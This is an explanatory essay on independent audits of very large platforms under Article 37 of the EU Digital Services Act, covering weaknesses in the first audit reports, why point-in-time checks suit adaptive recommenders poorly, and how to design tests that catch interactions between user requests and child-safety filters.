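Article 37 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. According to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the audit covers everything in the law's third chapter, including the duties to assess and reduce risks and to offer a feed without profiling. The auditors are entitled to all relevant data, including data about algorithms. No outside researcher has such access, so these audits ought to be the best.

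The first reports, published at the end of 2024, made little use of it. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, examined the work of EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. For Facebook, EY copied the wording of the law as its criteria and added Meta's definitions of terms such as "promptly". EY and Meta had agreed in their contract that EY would not interpret the law. In the YouTube report, EY declined to give any assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms.

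EY also did not raise an apparent failure of the request test. Campaigners had complained that the option of a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram wasn't "sticky", meaning that people's choice didn't last. Checking only that the option exists would not reveal this, but a tester who chose it and came back later would notice.

KPMG, which audited TikTok, gave no opinion on whether the company had met its duties to assess and reduce risks, because the Commission was already investigating its compliance with them. Holznagel finds no legal basis for leaving such gaps, and they fall where an audit would be most useful. FTI Consulting, which audited X, did assess compliance with the same duties during an investigation, and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust risk assessments.

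X replaced its auditor, FTI, for the second round, while the other platforms kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). A firm that chooses and pays its auditor can punish criticism this way, though the change doesn't prove that X did. Still, all 19 first-round reports except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions, according to the Dutch magazine Compact.

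*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to the auditing standard, which comes from financial auditing. There, an accountant inspects documents, interviews managers and confirms that a control works on the day of the visit. An approval process for invoices that works today will probably work tomorrow. But a recommender continually learns from new data and responds differently to each person, so a single check is weak evidence of how it will behave next month.

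Documents can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. They recommend that auditors simulate users and record how the recommender responds. A legally required audit could go further than outside researchers, because the auditor could choose the measure and the firm could supply the random assignment.

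### Seeing a video and being harmed by it

All these methods are better at measuring exposure (what the recommender shows an account) than at measuring harm. If a test account receives 500 sad videos, that proves the platform will send them, but not that they would make a person depressed. The effect depends on who is watching and what else is going on in their life.

For some duties, such as keeping dangerous stunts from the child, an auditor only needs to know what the system showed. Auditing a duty to protect people's wellbeing requires evidence about the people themselves. In a 2023 comparison of Twitter's rankings, users reported how tweets in their own feeds made them feel. An auditor could also follow volunteers for longer or randomly give some of them a safer ranking.

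Confusing risk with injury can lead a regulator to treat every sad video as an injury. A firm may also point out that nobody has proved an injury and keep taking a risk it had a duty to reduce.

### Passing one test and failing the other

A television that halves its true crime recommendations when the owner asks, but shows stunts to the child, passes the request test and fails the duty test. If the firm replaced all its recommendations with one fixed, child-safe row with the news in second place, the television would pass every duty test in the example, but the owner's requests would have no effect.

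Running the two tests separately can also miss a fault. Suppose the software removes stunt videos from the ordinary candidates whenever the child's profile is active. A second program then adds candidates that match the owner's requests, as Instagram's dedicated sourcing does, but this program does not apply the child filter.

| | Owner alone | Child's profile active |
|---|---|---|
| No request | Usual ranking | No stunt videos, so the duty test passes |
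| Owner has asked for more stunt videos | More stunt videos, so the request test passes | The second program puts stunt videos back |

An auditor who tested requests on an adult's account and child safety on a new account would pass this television. To find the fault, the auditor has to test the request on the child's profile. Ruling out a breach rate of 1% or more would take about 300 screens from that test, all without a breach.
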